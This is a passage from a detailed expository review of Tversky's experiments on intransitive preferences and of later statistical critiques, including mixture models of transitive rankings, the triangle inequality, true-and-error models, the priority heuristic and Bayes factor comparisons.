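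He then made four new sets of five applicants, with steps of 3, 6, 9 or 12 points in intellectual ability, and assigned each student to a set according to their threshold. He intended neighbouring applicants to differ by less than the threshold, applicants two steps apart to differ by exactly the threshold, and the rest to differ by more. About two weeks later, the students chose between each pair of applicants in their set three times, again with decoys mixed in. The counts he published for the 15 students add up to the following totals.

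| Steps apart | Intended gap in intellectual ability | Choices of the applicant with less intellectual ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below the threshold | 140 of 180 (78%) |
| 2 | equal to the threshold | 67 of 135 (50%) |
| 3 | above the threshold | 16 of 90 (18%) |
| 4 | above the threshold | 2 of 45 (4%) |

The students as a group were almost evenly split at the distance where Tversky expected them to switch. Group totals can form a cycle even if every student's preferences are transitive, because students may rank the applicants differently. Tversky therefore also analysed each student separately. One student always chose the applicant with more intellectual ability and had no cycles.

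Tversky had only three choices per pair, too few to use the likelihood ratio test properly, so he counted the sets of three applicants for which a student's majority choices formed a cycle. He found cycles in 46 of 150 sets, a proportion of .307. Some cycles would occur even if WST held, because when the true probability is near one half, the majority of three choices often favours the applicant the student is less likely to choose. Tversky estimated the expected proportion as .199 under WST and .302 under the semiorder. The observed proportion was significantly higher than the WST estimate (p < .01) and did not differ significantly from the semiorder estimate. It exceeded the WST estimate for every student except the one without cycles, and was closer to the semiorder estimate for 11 of the 15 students.

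The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone is from being transitive, as Regenwetter and colleagues argue. In their example, reversing one choice among 102 options creates 100 cycles. The same thing happened on a small scale in the first experiment. Subject 6's majority choices follow the order a, b, c, d, e except that they chose e over a, and that one exception creates three cycles of three gambles each. The proportion .307 is also not far above the .25 that coin flips would produce. The steady shift from 78 percent to 4 percent is better evidence that the students were choosing systematically, since coin flips would have given about 50 percent at every distance.

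### What the students said about their choices

After the gambling experiment, Tversky asked the students how they had chosen. Subject 4 said that neighbouring gambles differed little, so he took the one with the higher payoff, but that a and e, or b and e, differed enough for him to take the one with the higher probability. This describes his choices well. When Tversky asked whether choosing like this might lead to intransitivity, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The other students had not paid special attention to transitivity either, but once Tversky explained it, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

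None of the students who chose between applicants had noticed that their preferences were intransitive. A few denied it emphatically and asked to see the experimenter's record. When one student saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some decisions that way. He apparently didn't see that this rule could produce the cycles he had called a mistake.

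The great majority of the students thought that people's preferences are transitive and should be. Tversky offered several reasons why they overlooked their own cycles. They regarded transitivity as a matter of logic, so admitting a violation meant admitting an error in reasoning. In everyday life, people can also attribute a cycle to a change of taste, because they rarely face the same choice again. Most decisions also come in sequence, so someone who has picked y over x and then z over y usually keeps z and never compares it with x, which may no longer be available. Tversky doubted that the students' choices were necessarily irrational, even though most of the students would have called them irrational.

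### Screening, display and how common cycles are

Critics of the gambling experiment often point to the screening. Birnbaum and Gutierrez object that Tversky kept only the students who looked most intransitive in the preliminary session, and that even some of these did not look intransitive later. Tversky argued that selecting people by an independent criterion has no bearing on whether a given person consistently violates WST. This is right for the individual tests, which screening would have biased only if he had selected and tested students on the same data. Each student made 200 new choices in the main experiment, so passing the screening by luck did not make a student more likely to look intransitive there.

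Ranyard and colleagues treated the screening as a prediction and tested how well such predictions work. They looked at Tversky's data and three later studies that used versions of his gambles. Two of those studies also included people whom a similar criterion would have excluded. The screening identifies a real difference between people. A model that violates WST best described about two thirds of those whom the criterion predicted to have cycles, but only about 15 percent of the others.

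Tversky's screening prevents an estimate of how common cycles are, because he never tested the ten students he turned away. The five for whom he rejected WST are 28 percent of the original 18, but this figure treats the ten untested students as transitive, relies on his flawed test, and comes from a tiny sample at one university. Later studies that applied his criterion to all participants found very different rates. Birnbaum and Gutierrez cite two in which about a third of participants met it, but in their own first experiment, which used the same probabilities as Tversky's, only 7.6 percent of 417 students did. When they multiplied the prizes by 100, 9.3 percent of 327 students met it.

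Part of the difference probably comes from the display. Birnbaum and Gutierrez had given the probabilities as numbers, so in a second experiment they showed everyone discs and randomly chose who would also see the percentages. Of those who saw only discs, 17 percent met the criterion, compared with 6 percent of those who also saw percentages. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that some people cannot see the difference between two similar discs. They would treat the probabilities as equal and sensibly take the higher payoff, which could produce a cycle even if they followed no intransitive rule. Tversky's discs were especially hard to compare because he centred the black sector on the vertical, so each of its edges moved by only 7.5 degrees from one gamble to the next.

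This explanation does not fit subject 4, who said he had noticed the small differences and chosen to disregard them. It may fit some of the others, because Tversky had deliberately made the probabilities hard to judge. Other conditions also mattered, since considerably fewer students met his criterion in pilot studies where he tested them in groups and gave the applicants only two scores.

Each proportion in the gambling experiment combines choices from five weekly sessions. Tversky published only these combined proportions, which do not show whether a student's cycles came from a transitive ranking that changed from week to week.

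## Whether changing but transitive preferences explain the data

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that transitive rankings that change from one choice to the next could explain nearly all of Tversky's results. By then, statisticians had known for 25 years that his significance test was also faulty.

### The error in Tversky's test

Tversky used the statistic Q to measure how badly a subject's choices fit weak stochastic transitivity (WST), and a chi-square distribution to judge how large Q could be by chance. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, showed that this distribution is wrong for WST, which only requires certain probabilities to be on the correct side of one half. The distribution is right for a hypothesis that fixes probabilities at exact values, such as P(x,y) = 1/2.

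Suppose, for example, we test the hypothesis that a coin lands heads at most half the time, and the coin is in fact fair. In about half of all experiments, heads will come up no more than half the time, so the data will fit the hypothesis perfectly and Q will be zero. Q follows a chi-square distribution only in the other half. With several inequalities, the correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions with different degrees of freedom, and the weights depend on how the boundaries of the inequalities meet near the best-fitting probabilities.

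With five options, the inequalities combine in a complicated way, because WST allows 120 patterns of majority choices. Tversky tried to allow for the inequalities by counting one degree of freedom for each proportion he replaced by one half. But this count includes only the inequalities that a subject happened to violate, and the subject could have violated others by chance.

With the correct kind of distribution, Iverson and Falmagne found a significant violation of WST for only one subject. Ranyard and colleagues later found three. The difference probably arises because Iverson and Falmagne used the most conservative distribution that WST allows, as *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* notes.

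Few researchers noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They also found 110 studies published after 1985 that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice models.

### The adviser and the three meeting places

Regenwetter and colleagues also object to WST itself, and would do so even if the test had been correct. In their example, a doctoral student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places on campus. She always takes the one nearer to where she has just taught, which depends on the day:

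| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

Jim offers his adviser each pair of places 30 times. She chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, which violates WST. But on any given day she ranks the three places by distance, so her preferences that day cannot form a cycle.

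This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 for elections. If three voters rank the candidates x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The majority preference is cyclic although every voter's ranking is transitive. Tversky defined preference as what a person chooses at least half the time, which in effect takes a majority vote across occasions. By his definition, a person's preferences can therefore be cyclic even if their ranking is transitive on every occasion.

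Jim considers moving to another adviser, who takes the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. These choices satisfy WST, but nobody who always picks the nearer place could make them. The alumni centre would have to be nearer than the library 90 percent of the time, and the library nearer than the coffee shop 90 percent of the time. Both would be true at least 80 percent of the time, so the alumni centre would be nearer than the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, which is more than the 70 percent observed. This adviser therefore satisfies WST even though their rankings cannot always be transitive, while the adviser whose rankings are always transitive violates it.

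### The mixture model and the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a mixture model in place of WST. It assumes that a person holds a transitive ranking of the options at each choice and follows it without error, but may hold a different ranking at the next choice. P(x,y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. The model does not restrict which transitive rankings a person may hold or how often.

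In a utility version of the model, the person always takes the option with the higher utility at that moment, but their utility function varies. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that the two versions imply the same choice probabilities. Someone who fits the mixture model is thus a utility maximiser at each moment, even if no single utility function describes their majority choices.

The model limits how strong a cycle can be. A single transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". Averaging over all the rankings a person holds gives

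P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2.

In forced choice, P(z,x) = 1 − P(x,z), so this is the same as

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1,

which is called the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser is exactly at the limit, with three probabilities of two thirds. If all three majorities in a cycle are larger than two thirds, changing transitive rankings cannot explain it. The second adviser violates the inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

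Any three options give two triangle inequalities, one for each direction of the cycle, so five options give 20. Every mixture of rankings satisfies them. For up to five options, if choice probabilities satisfy all the triangle inequalities, some mixture of rankings produces those probabilities. With more options, further conditions are needed. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* gives a total of 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

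The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had called the mixture model difficult to reject, which is largely true with three options but not with five. Two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities for three options satisfy the model, compared with three quarters for WST. With five options, only about 5 percent satisfy the mixture model and about 12 percent satisfy WST. Fewer than 3 percent satisfy both, so combinations that satisfy one condition often violate the other.

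### Tversky's subjects under the mixture model

Subject 1's majority choices include the cycle a over b, b over d, and d over a. This cycle violates WST but satisfies the triangle inequality, because .75 + .65 − .45 = .95, which is less than 1. Someone would choose in exactly these proportions if they ranked the gambles, from best to worst, abd 40 percent of the time, dab 30 percent, bda 25 percent and adb 5 percent.

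The cycle of a over c, c over e, and e over a violates both conditions, because .70 + .60 − .15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But each of these proportions comes from only 20 choices. Subject 1 chose a over c 14 times, c over e 12 times and a over e 3 times. If the counts had been 13, 11 and 4, the sum would have been exactly 1.

Subject 1's choices violate six of the 20 triangle inequalities, all by small amounts, and changing five of the 200 choices would satisfy all 20. A test of the whole data set therefore gives p = .34, so if the mixture model were true, chance would produce a misfit this large about a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues used Davis-Stober's 2009 method for finding the correct weights for the chi-square mixture.

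The cycle of all five gambles that Tversky predicted gives the same impression. Any transitive ranking contradicts at least one of the cycle's five preferences. Under the mixture model, a person should therefore follow the cycle in at most 80 of the 100 relevant choices on average. Subject 1 did so in 82. The table gives this count for each subject, calculated from Tversky's data, next to the results of the two tests.

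| Subject | Choices in line with the predicted cycle (of 100) | Tversky's test of WST at the .05 level | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | rejected | p = .34 |
| 2 | 67 | rejected | p = .59 |
| 3 | 85 | rejected | p = .01 |
| 4 | 73 | rejected | p = .25 |
| 5 | 66 | not rejected | p = .20 |
| 6 | 85 | rejected | p = .05 |
| 7 | 53 | not rejected | perfect fit |
| 8 | 48 | not rejected | perfect fit |

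Subjects 2, 4 and 5 are below 80 but violate triangle inequalities for particular sets of three gambles. The number of violations is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, since subject 5 violates one inequality but has a lower p value than subject 1, who violates six.

Regenwetter and colleagues count only subject 3's violation as significant, and suggest that even this could be chance. Tversky had selected these eight students from 18, and if the other ten would have shown no significant violation, one in 18 is about what chance produces at the .05 level. This argument seems a little hasty, because subject 3's p value is .01, lower than the .05 level requires, and subject 6's result is borderline. The mixture model explains subject 1's choices well, but subject 3's less well.

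### Other data and a new experiment

Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the test to 107 data sets from other studies, in which many people had each answered every question once. The pooled choice proportions violated the model in 12 data sets. Four of these violations were statistically significant, which is no more than one would expect by chance.

We can learn little about individuals from these results. If some participants share the same cycle of three options and the rest are spread evenly over the six rankings, the pooled proportions satisfy the triangle inequality as long as the first group is no more than a third of the total. Regenwetter and colleagues also gave the pooled data little weight, partly because some of the studies let participants go back and change their answers.

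Regenwetter and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had given unselected individuals the same choices many times. One tested five people and produced no significant violations. In the other, by Thomas Waite, four of 12 gray jays violated the model significantly. If the model were true of all 12, four or more significant results at the .05 level would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that violations seem to occur only at the rate expected from chance, but this is hard to reconcile with the jay results.

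For their own experiment they recruited 18 students at the University of Illinois without screening them. Each student chose between gambles from three sets of five:

- Tversky's gambles with the prizes adjusted for inflation, from $28.00 down to $22.40.
- Gambles that all had an expected value of $8.80, which should make the trade-off between payoff and probability harder.
- Gambles for gift certificates, such as about 40 movie rentals or about 15 sandwiches.

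A computer showed the probabilities as sectors of a disc, as Tversky had done. It presented pairs from the three sets and a set of unrelated gambles in turn, so that students would not recognise a pair they had seen before. Each student chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, and at the end played one of the gambles they had chosen.

The 18 students each responded to three sets, giving 54 data sets. The mixture model fitted perfectly in well over half of these and failed significantly in two. Two failures in 54 is below the 5 percent that chance would produce, but both came from the same student, in the two sets with cash prizes. If two false alarms fell at random among the 54 data sets, they would belong to the same student less than 4 percent of the time, so this student may well be a real exception.

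Failing to reject a model means little if the test would rarely detect that it is false. To check how often the test would detect this, Regenwetter and colleagues picked 1,000 random combinations of choice probabilities that violate the model and simulated 20 choices per pair from each. The test rejected the model 76.6 percent of the time, and none of the 1,000 simulated data sets fitted it perfectly. This shows that the students were not choosing arbitrarily. But most random combinations are much further from the model than a person with occasional or weak cycles would be. If subject 1's true choice probabilities equalled the observed proportions, they would violate the model, yet the test did not reject it for that subject.

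The new data also contained few majority cycles. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* reports significant violations of WST in only three of the 54 data sets, again about as many as chance would produce. WST and the mixture model both fitted 34 of the data sets perfectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cycles are uncommon among unscreened students choosing between gambles like Tversky's, but weaker evidence that changing rankings caused the cycles Tversky found, because it hardly reproduced them.

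### What a good fit does not rule out

Preferences that are sometimes or even always cyclic can also satisfy the triangle inequality. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes someone who follows a cycle in 66 of 100 rounds of questions and the reverse cycle in the other 34. This person's choice proportions are almost identical to those of Jim's adviser. Only the pattern of answers within each round could distinguish the two, and Birnbaum notes that no record of this pattern survives for Tversky's data.

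Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture with cyclic preferences might fit the same data, but argue for keeping the simplest adequate model until someone finds a better one. They later tested one such alternative with Ying Guo, in a reply to Birnbaum that Guo (2018) reprints in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*. In this model, a person follows a lexicographic semiorder at each choice, but the thresholds and the order of the attributes may vary. This allows 111 patterns of preference for Tversky's gambles, some transitive and some cyclic. The test rejected the model for three of Tversky's eight subjects, leaving it a possible explanation for the other five. It also rejected the model for nine of the 18 unscreened students on the updated version of Tversky's gambles, where the transitive mixture had failed for one. Guo's own Bayesian comparison favoured models that allow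 cycles for all eight of Tversky's subjects.

It is also unclear whether people's rankings would change in the way the mixture model needs. The adviser's choices form a cycle only because the three buildings are not in a straight row. If they were in a row with the library in the middle, the library could never be the farthest of the three, and she would have no majority cycle wherever she taught. Tversky's gambles resemble buildings in a row, since each offers a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before.

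To produce subject 1's cycle of a, c and e, the rankings must often put c last, even though c is between the other two in both payoff and probability. If a ranking has a above c and c is not last, it must be a, c, e, which also has a above e. Subject 1 chose a over c 70 percent of the time but a over e only 15 percent, so c would have to be last in most of the rankings with a above c. Even if one adjusts the three proportions just enough to satisfy the triangle inequality, c must come last at least 40 percent of the time.

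A simple change in taste would not have this effect. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who becomes less sensitive to probability during an experiment. In Tversky's lettering, the person's ranking goes from e, d, c, b, a to d, c, e, b, a, then to b, c, a, d, e, and finally to a, b, c, d, e. None of these rankings puts c below both a and e. The mixture model permits rankings that put c last, but it does not explain why someone would hold them so often, or why the cycles went in the direction Tversky predicted. Tversky's account explains the direction, since people who ignore small differences in probability would choose this way.

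Another weakness of the statistical test is that it assumes a person's choices are independent of one another. The triangle inequality itself does not require independence, and it also holds for averages over a period in which the probabilities change. But Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) acknowledge in *Reply* that they know of no way to test the inequality statistically without assuming independence. If a person keeps one ranking for a whole session, 20 answers spread over five sessions contain less information than 20 independent answers, and chance can produce larger deviations than the test allows for.

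Cha and colleagues defend the assumption that the 18 Illinois students' repeated choices were independent. For each student and each pair of gambles, they compared how often the student switched from one gamble to the other between successive showings of the pair with the number of switches expected under independence. Of 540 tests, about 3 percent rejected independence, which is within the expected rate of false alarms. But each test used only 20 answers. A student who takes each gamble half the time should switch 9.5 times on average, and the test rejects independence only if there are at most five switches or at least 14. It could easily miss a slow drift, and Birnbaum found signs of one in the same data.

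Forced choice makes the results harder to interpret because the test assumes that people always rank all the options without ties. Five options allow 120 such rankings, but 154,303 transitive relations if people can also be indifferent between options or unable to compare them. Rejecting the model therefore does not by itself show that preferences are intransitive.

Suppose a student has no preference between a and b or between b and c, because the probabilities are so close, but does prefer c to a. A single strict preference cannot form a cycle. But if the experimenter requires a choice and the student breaks ties by taking the larger payoff, the student will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a every time, which violates the triangle inequality as badly as possible. Whether the student has cyclic preferences then depends on whether taking the larger payoff expresses a preference or is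 only a way of answering when an answer is required. Tversky's procedure could not distinguish between the two. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober later let participants report indifference, and found that a mixture of transitive rankings with ties could also account for those answers.

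## Later tests that separate preference from error

If someone chooses x over y in 15 of 20 showings, we cannot tell from that count whether the other five choices were slips or changes of mind. Tversky's test and the mixture model are both based on such counts. Later researchers added other evidence, such as whether people repeat their choices a few minutes later and how quickly they choose.

### Estimating error rates from repeated choices

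The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum favours over the mixture model, assumes that people keep the same preferences during a short session but sometimes make errors when answering. If someone sees the same pair twice in a session and gives different answers, one must be an error.

Suppose 20 percent of a group choose x over y. Perhaps 20 percent of the group prefer x and nobody makes a mistake, or perhaps everyone prefers y and each person chooses x by mistake with probability 0.2. Showing the pair a second time separates these explanations. In the first case, nobody changes their answer, and 20 percent choose x both times. In the second, 32 percent change their answer, and only 4 percent choose x both times.

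More generally, let q be the probability of a slip on this pair and p the proportion of people who prefer x. If slips are independent and equally likely in both directions, then

P(different answers) = 2q(1 − q)

P(x both times) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The first equation gives q, and the second then gives p. If 32 percent of people change their answer, q is 0.2 (the model assumes that q is below 0.5). If 34 percent choose x both times, p is 0.5.

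The same reasoning applies to cycles. Suppose everyone ranks x over y over z and slips on each pair with probability 0.1. About 8 percent will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x in a single round, but fewer than 1 percent will do so in both of two rounds. People whose preferences really form this cycle will, with the same error rate, produce it in both rounds more than half the time. Repeated cycles are therefore much better evidence of intransitive preferences than single ones. The model allows all eight possible patterns of preference among three options, including the two that are intransitive, and a different error rate for each pair.

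Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this method on Tversky's gambles a, c and e. Of the 417 students who saw the original prizes, five repeated the cycle Tversky predicted and five repeated the opposite one. Of the 327 who saw prizes 100 times larger, one repeated the predicted cycle and one repeated the opposite. Using the model, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second had cyclic preferences. The model did not fit either group exactly, partly because some people make errors much more often than others. When they allowed for this in the first group, the fit became acceptable and the estimate fell to 3 percent.

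Cycles were more common when people saw the probabilities only as discs. That condition had 361 people, some of them students and some recruited online. About 6 percent of them are estimated to have had cyclic preferences, compared with between 1 and 2 percent of those who also saw the percentages. A version of the model without cyclic preferences fits the disc data badly, so slips probably do not explain all of these cycles.

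These estimates miss some people with intransitive preferences, because they cover only three of the five gambles: a, c and e. Suppose someone chooses the higher payoff when two gambles are one step apart, and the higher probability when they are two or more steps apart. That person would choose e over c, c over a, and e over a, which is transitive. But they would also choose a over b and b over c, which forms a cycle with their choice of c over a.

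### The priority heuristic

Birnbaum and Gutierrez also wanted to test a theory on which most people should have cycles. Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 as a description of how people usually choose between gambles. For gambles with two possible prizes, it has three steps:

1. Compare the lowest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize in either gamble, take the gamble with the higher one.
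2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of winning the larger prize. If they differ by at least 0.1, take the gamble with the higher probability.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher top prize.

All of Tversky's gambles have a lowest prize of zero, so the heuristic's first step never determines the choice. In the seven pairs of gambles that are one or two steps apart, the probabilities differ by about 0.04 or 0.08, and the heuristic selects the higher payoff. In the other three pairs, they differ by at least 0.125, so it selects the higher probability. These selections match the majority choices of Tversky's subject 1 in all ten pairs.

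In every group that Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested, the majority chose the gamble with the higher probability of winning in all ten pairs, so the heuristic correctly predicted the majority choice in only three. Two of the 744 students in the first experiment showed the complete pattern it predicts.

Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, tried gambles with larger differences. One set offered a 70 percent chance of $100, a 78 percent chance of $50, and an 85 percent chance of $25. The heuristic selects $100 over $50 and $50 over $25, because the probabilities differ by less than 10 percentage points, but it selects the 85 percent chance of $25 over the 70 percent chance of $100. In this last pair, 84 percent of the 266 students chose the gamble for $100. Eighteen students showed the predicted cycle in this set and nine in a nearly identical set,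 but nobody showed it in both. Under the true-and-error model, the estimated share of people with cyclic preferences is zero.

This test is weaker evidence against the heuristic than it looks. Brandstätter and colleagues had said that the heuristic is inaccurate when one gamble has more than twice the expected value of the other, and the expected values in the last pair are $70 and about $21. Tversky's gambles differ in expected value by at most 25 percent, so Birnbaum and Gutierrez's results are stronger evidence against the heuristic.

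In another of Birnbaum's studies, 41 of 242 students (17 percent) showed the predicted cycle. A model in which everyone has transitive preferences still fits those data if people make errors 24 percent of the time on one of the three pairs, but only 10 and 2 percent of the time on the other two. Error could therefore explain the cycles, but this explanation is less secure than when the same people fail to repeat a cycle.

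The failure of the priority heuristic leaves open whether some people follow another lexicographic semiorder, with different thresholds or a different order of attributes. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested the whole family with two questions:

| Chance of the higher prize | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Estimated share who prefer the safer gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.25, otherwise $3.25 | $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 95% |
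| 95% | $4.25, otherwise $3.25 | $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 7% |

Within each question, both gambles have the same probability, and the differences in prizes are the same in both questions. Someone who compares attributes separately should therefore make the same choice twice. This holds for any lexicographic semiorder and for an additive difference model that treats probabilities and prizes as separate attributes. Most people switched, as one would expect if they multiply prizes by probabilities in some way.

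Of the 37 people in this experiment who met Tversky's criterion for intransitivity, 26 switched in this way both times they answered the two questions. Those 26 cannot have been following a lexicographic semiorder throughout. They may still have compared Tversky's gambles attribute by attribute, since those gambles are simpler and people may use different methods for different choices.

### Cycles in individuals over many sessions

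An estimate that 5 percent of a group's preferences are cyclic could mean that a few people always have cycles or that many people sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gave 24 students the same choices in 30 short sessions, with every pair appearing twice in each session. The gambles came from a study in which David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had found many cycles. In each gamble, the prize depends on whether a marble drawn from an urn is red, white or blue, and the three colours are equally likely:

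| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble x pays more than y on red and white, y pays more than z on white and blue, and z pays more than x on red and blue. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May's students showed the same kind of cycle when they chose the partner who was better on two of three criteria.

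Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to be answering at random. Most of the other 22 had transitive preferences, but there was significant evidence that seven had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Across these seven students, the estimated share of cyclic preferences ranged from 8 to 95 percent. Three followed the cycle described above, and four followed the opposite one.

One student's choices changed during the experiment. For about two thirds of the sessions, the student made mostly transitive choices in two of the four sets of gambles and gave mixed answers in the other two. In the last eight sessions, the student chose in the predicted cycle every time, in all four sets. Yet the student's choice proportions over the whole experiment satisfied the triangle inequality in every set, and weak stochastic transitivity (WST) in three of the four. Anyone who looked only at these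 proportions would probably conclude that the student's preferences were transitive. The proportions for two of the other six students also satisfied the triangle inequality.

Seven out of 22 is a much larger share than Birnbaum and Gutierrez found, but the gambles were different, and Birnbaum had picked the four sets that produced the most cycles in the earlier study. The students also answered 780 questions within two hours. Under those conditions, some may have settled on a quick rule that they would not use for a single choice.

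### Objections to relying on choice proportions

Birnbaum had objected that choice proportions can satisfy the triangle inequality even when the preferences behind them are cyclic, and the student who switched to a cycle is an actual case. Errors can also make choices violate the inequality when the preferences are transitive. The choices of Jim's second adviser violate it, but an adviser with one fixed ranking could produce them by making errors 30 percent of the time between the alumni centre and the coffee shop and 10 percent of the time on each of the other two pairs.

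Birnbaum's second objection is that the statistical test of the mixture model assumes people's choices are independent, when they are not. This is clearest when one pools the answers of different people. Of the 327 students who saw the larger prizes, 47 chose gamble a over gamble c both times. If the two answers were independent, only about 12 would have done so. The reason is that some people prefer a and others prefer c. The true-and-error model, which assumes that errors are independent but choices are not, fits these data well.

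Pooled data do not show whether one person's choices are independent, so Birnbaum also examined the 18 Illinois students whom Regenwetter and colleagues had tested. He compared each student's answers between every pair of rounds, and for 15 of the 18, the answers were less alike when the rounds were further apart. If the order of the rounds made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time. Birnbaum found the same tendency in 21 of 22 students in his own later experiment, so students' preferences seem to drift.

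Examining each round separately can also reveal possible cycles. One of the Illinois students chose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over a in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the student had a mixture of transitive rankings and made each choice independently, this pattern would appear in at most 32 percent of rounds on average, and the chance of it appearing in 12 or more of the 20 rounds would be less than 1 percent. However, Birnbaum noticed the pattern after looking at several sets of gambles and 18 students, and he accepts that it may not be real.

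### Comparing cyclic and transitive models

Significance tests of WST and the triangle inequality show whether someone's choices are compatible with transitivity, but not whether a model that allows cycles would explain them better. To make that comparison, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, simplified Tversky's additive difference model to two parameters per person.

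Because Tversky's gambles are evenly spaced, the number of steps between two gambles, n, determines how much they differ in both payoff and probability. The simplified model assumes that the strength of a person's preference for the higher payoff changes steadily with n:

strength = a₀ + a₁n.

The logistic function turns this strength into a choice probability:

P(higher payoff) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁n))).

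When the strength is zero, the person chooses each gamble half the time. If the strength changes sign between one and four steps, which happens when −a₀/a₁ is between 1 and 4, the person's majority choices form a cycle. If the sign changes between two and three steps, five of the ten sets of three gambles form cycles. If it changes between one and two steps, or between three and four, three sets do.

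For subject 1, the best estimates are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98, so the strength reaches zero at about 2.6 steps. The table compares this model's predictions with those of a threshold model, which has one choice probability below the threshold and another above it.

| Steps apart | Subject 1's choices of the higher payoff | Simplified additive difference model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
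| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

Ranyard and colleagues compared the two models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one model to its probability under another, with each probability averaged over all the parameter values that model allows. Their baseline model let all ten choice probabilities take any value. Subject 1's choices are about 1,400 times as probable under the simplified additive difference model as under this baseline, but only about 10 times as probable under the threshold model as under the baseline.

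The mixture model does much worse, with a Bayes factor of 0.10 against the same baseline. If we first treat every combination of choice probabilities as equally likely, the triangle inequality has about a 5 percent probability of holding, and subject 1's choices lower that to about half a percent. Yet the significance test did not reject the mixture model for this subject, because a mixture at the edge of what the model allows could have produced these choices. The Bayes factor is low because most mixtures would have been very unlikely to produce them.

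Ranyard and colleagues then fitted their models to four replications of Tversky's gambling experiment. Henry Montgomery's 1977 study, like Tversky's, kept only people who had seemed intransitive in an earlier session. The other three studies included everyone. For each condition, the table shows how many people's choices are best explained, according to the Bayes factors, by a model whose probabilities violate it.

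| Study | People | Violate WST | Violate the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969), screened | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery (1977), screened | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | 29 | 11 | 8 |

In the three unscreened studies, 31 of 77 people (40 percent) had cyclic majority choices by this measure, or 24 by significance tests. Both shares are far above the 1 to 6 percent that Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated, partly because the two teams used different criteria. Ranyard and colleagues count anyone whose choice probabilities form a cycle anywhere among the five gambles, while Birnbaum and Gutierrez count people whose preferences among a, c and e are cyclic at a single time. The people in the smaller studies also faced each pair at least ten times, which gave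 them more opportunity to settle into a rule.

A person who violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST) may still have a transitive ranking at every moment, if that ranking changes between choices. For Tversky's subjects 2 and 4, the probabilities in the best-fitting additive difference model satisfy the triangle inequality, so some mixture of transitive rankings could produce exactly these probabilities. The additive difference model describes these subjects more simply than the general mixture model does, but this is not evidence that their preferences were cyclic at any moment. Subjects 1, 3 and 6 are harder to explain with the mixture model because their best-fitting probabilities violate the triangle inequality, although subject 1's largest sum is 1.08, only slightly above the limit of 1.

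The comparison is also uneven, because the additive difference model makes precise predictions designed for Tversky's gambles, while WST and the mixture model allow a huge range of choice probabilities. Correct predictions raise a model's Bayes factor more when they are precise. A transitive model that specified how a person's rankings change might do better than the general mixture model, but Ranyard and colleagues did not test one. The only precise transitive model they tested assumes that a person favours payoff or probability to the same degree in every pair. It best explained the choices of half of the Illinois students.

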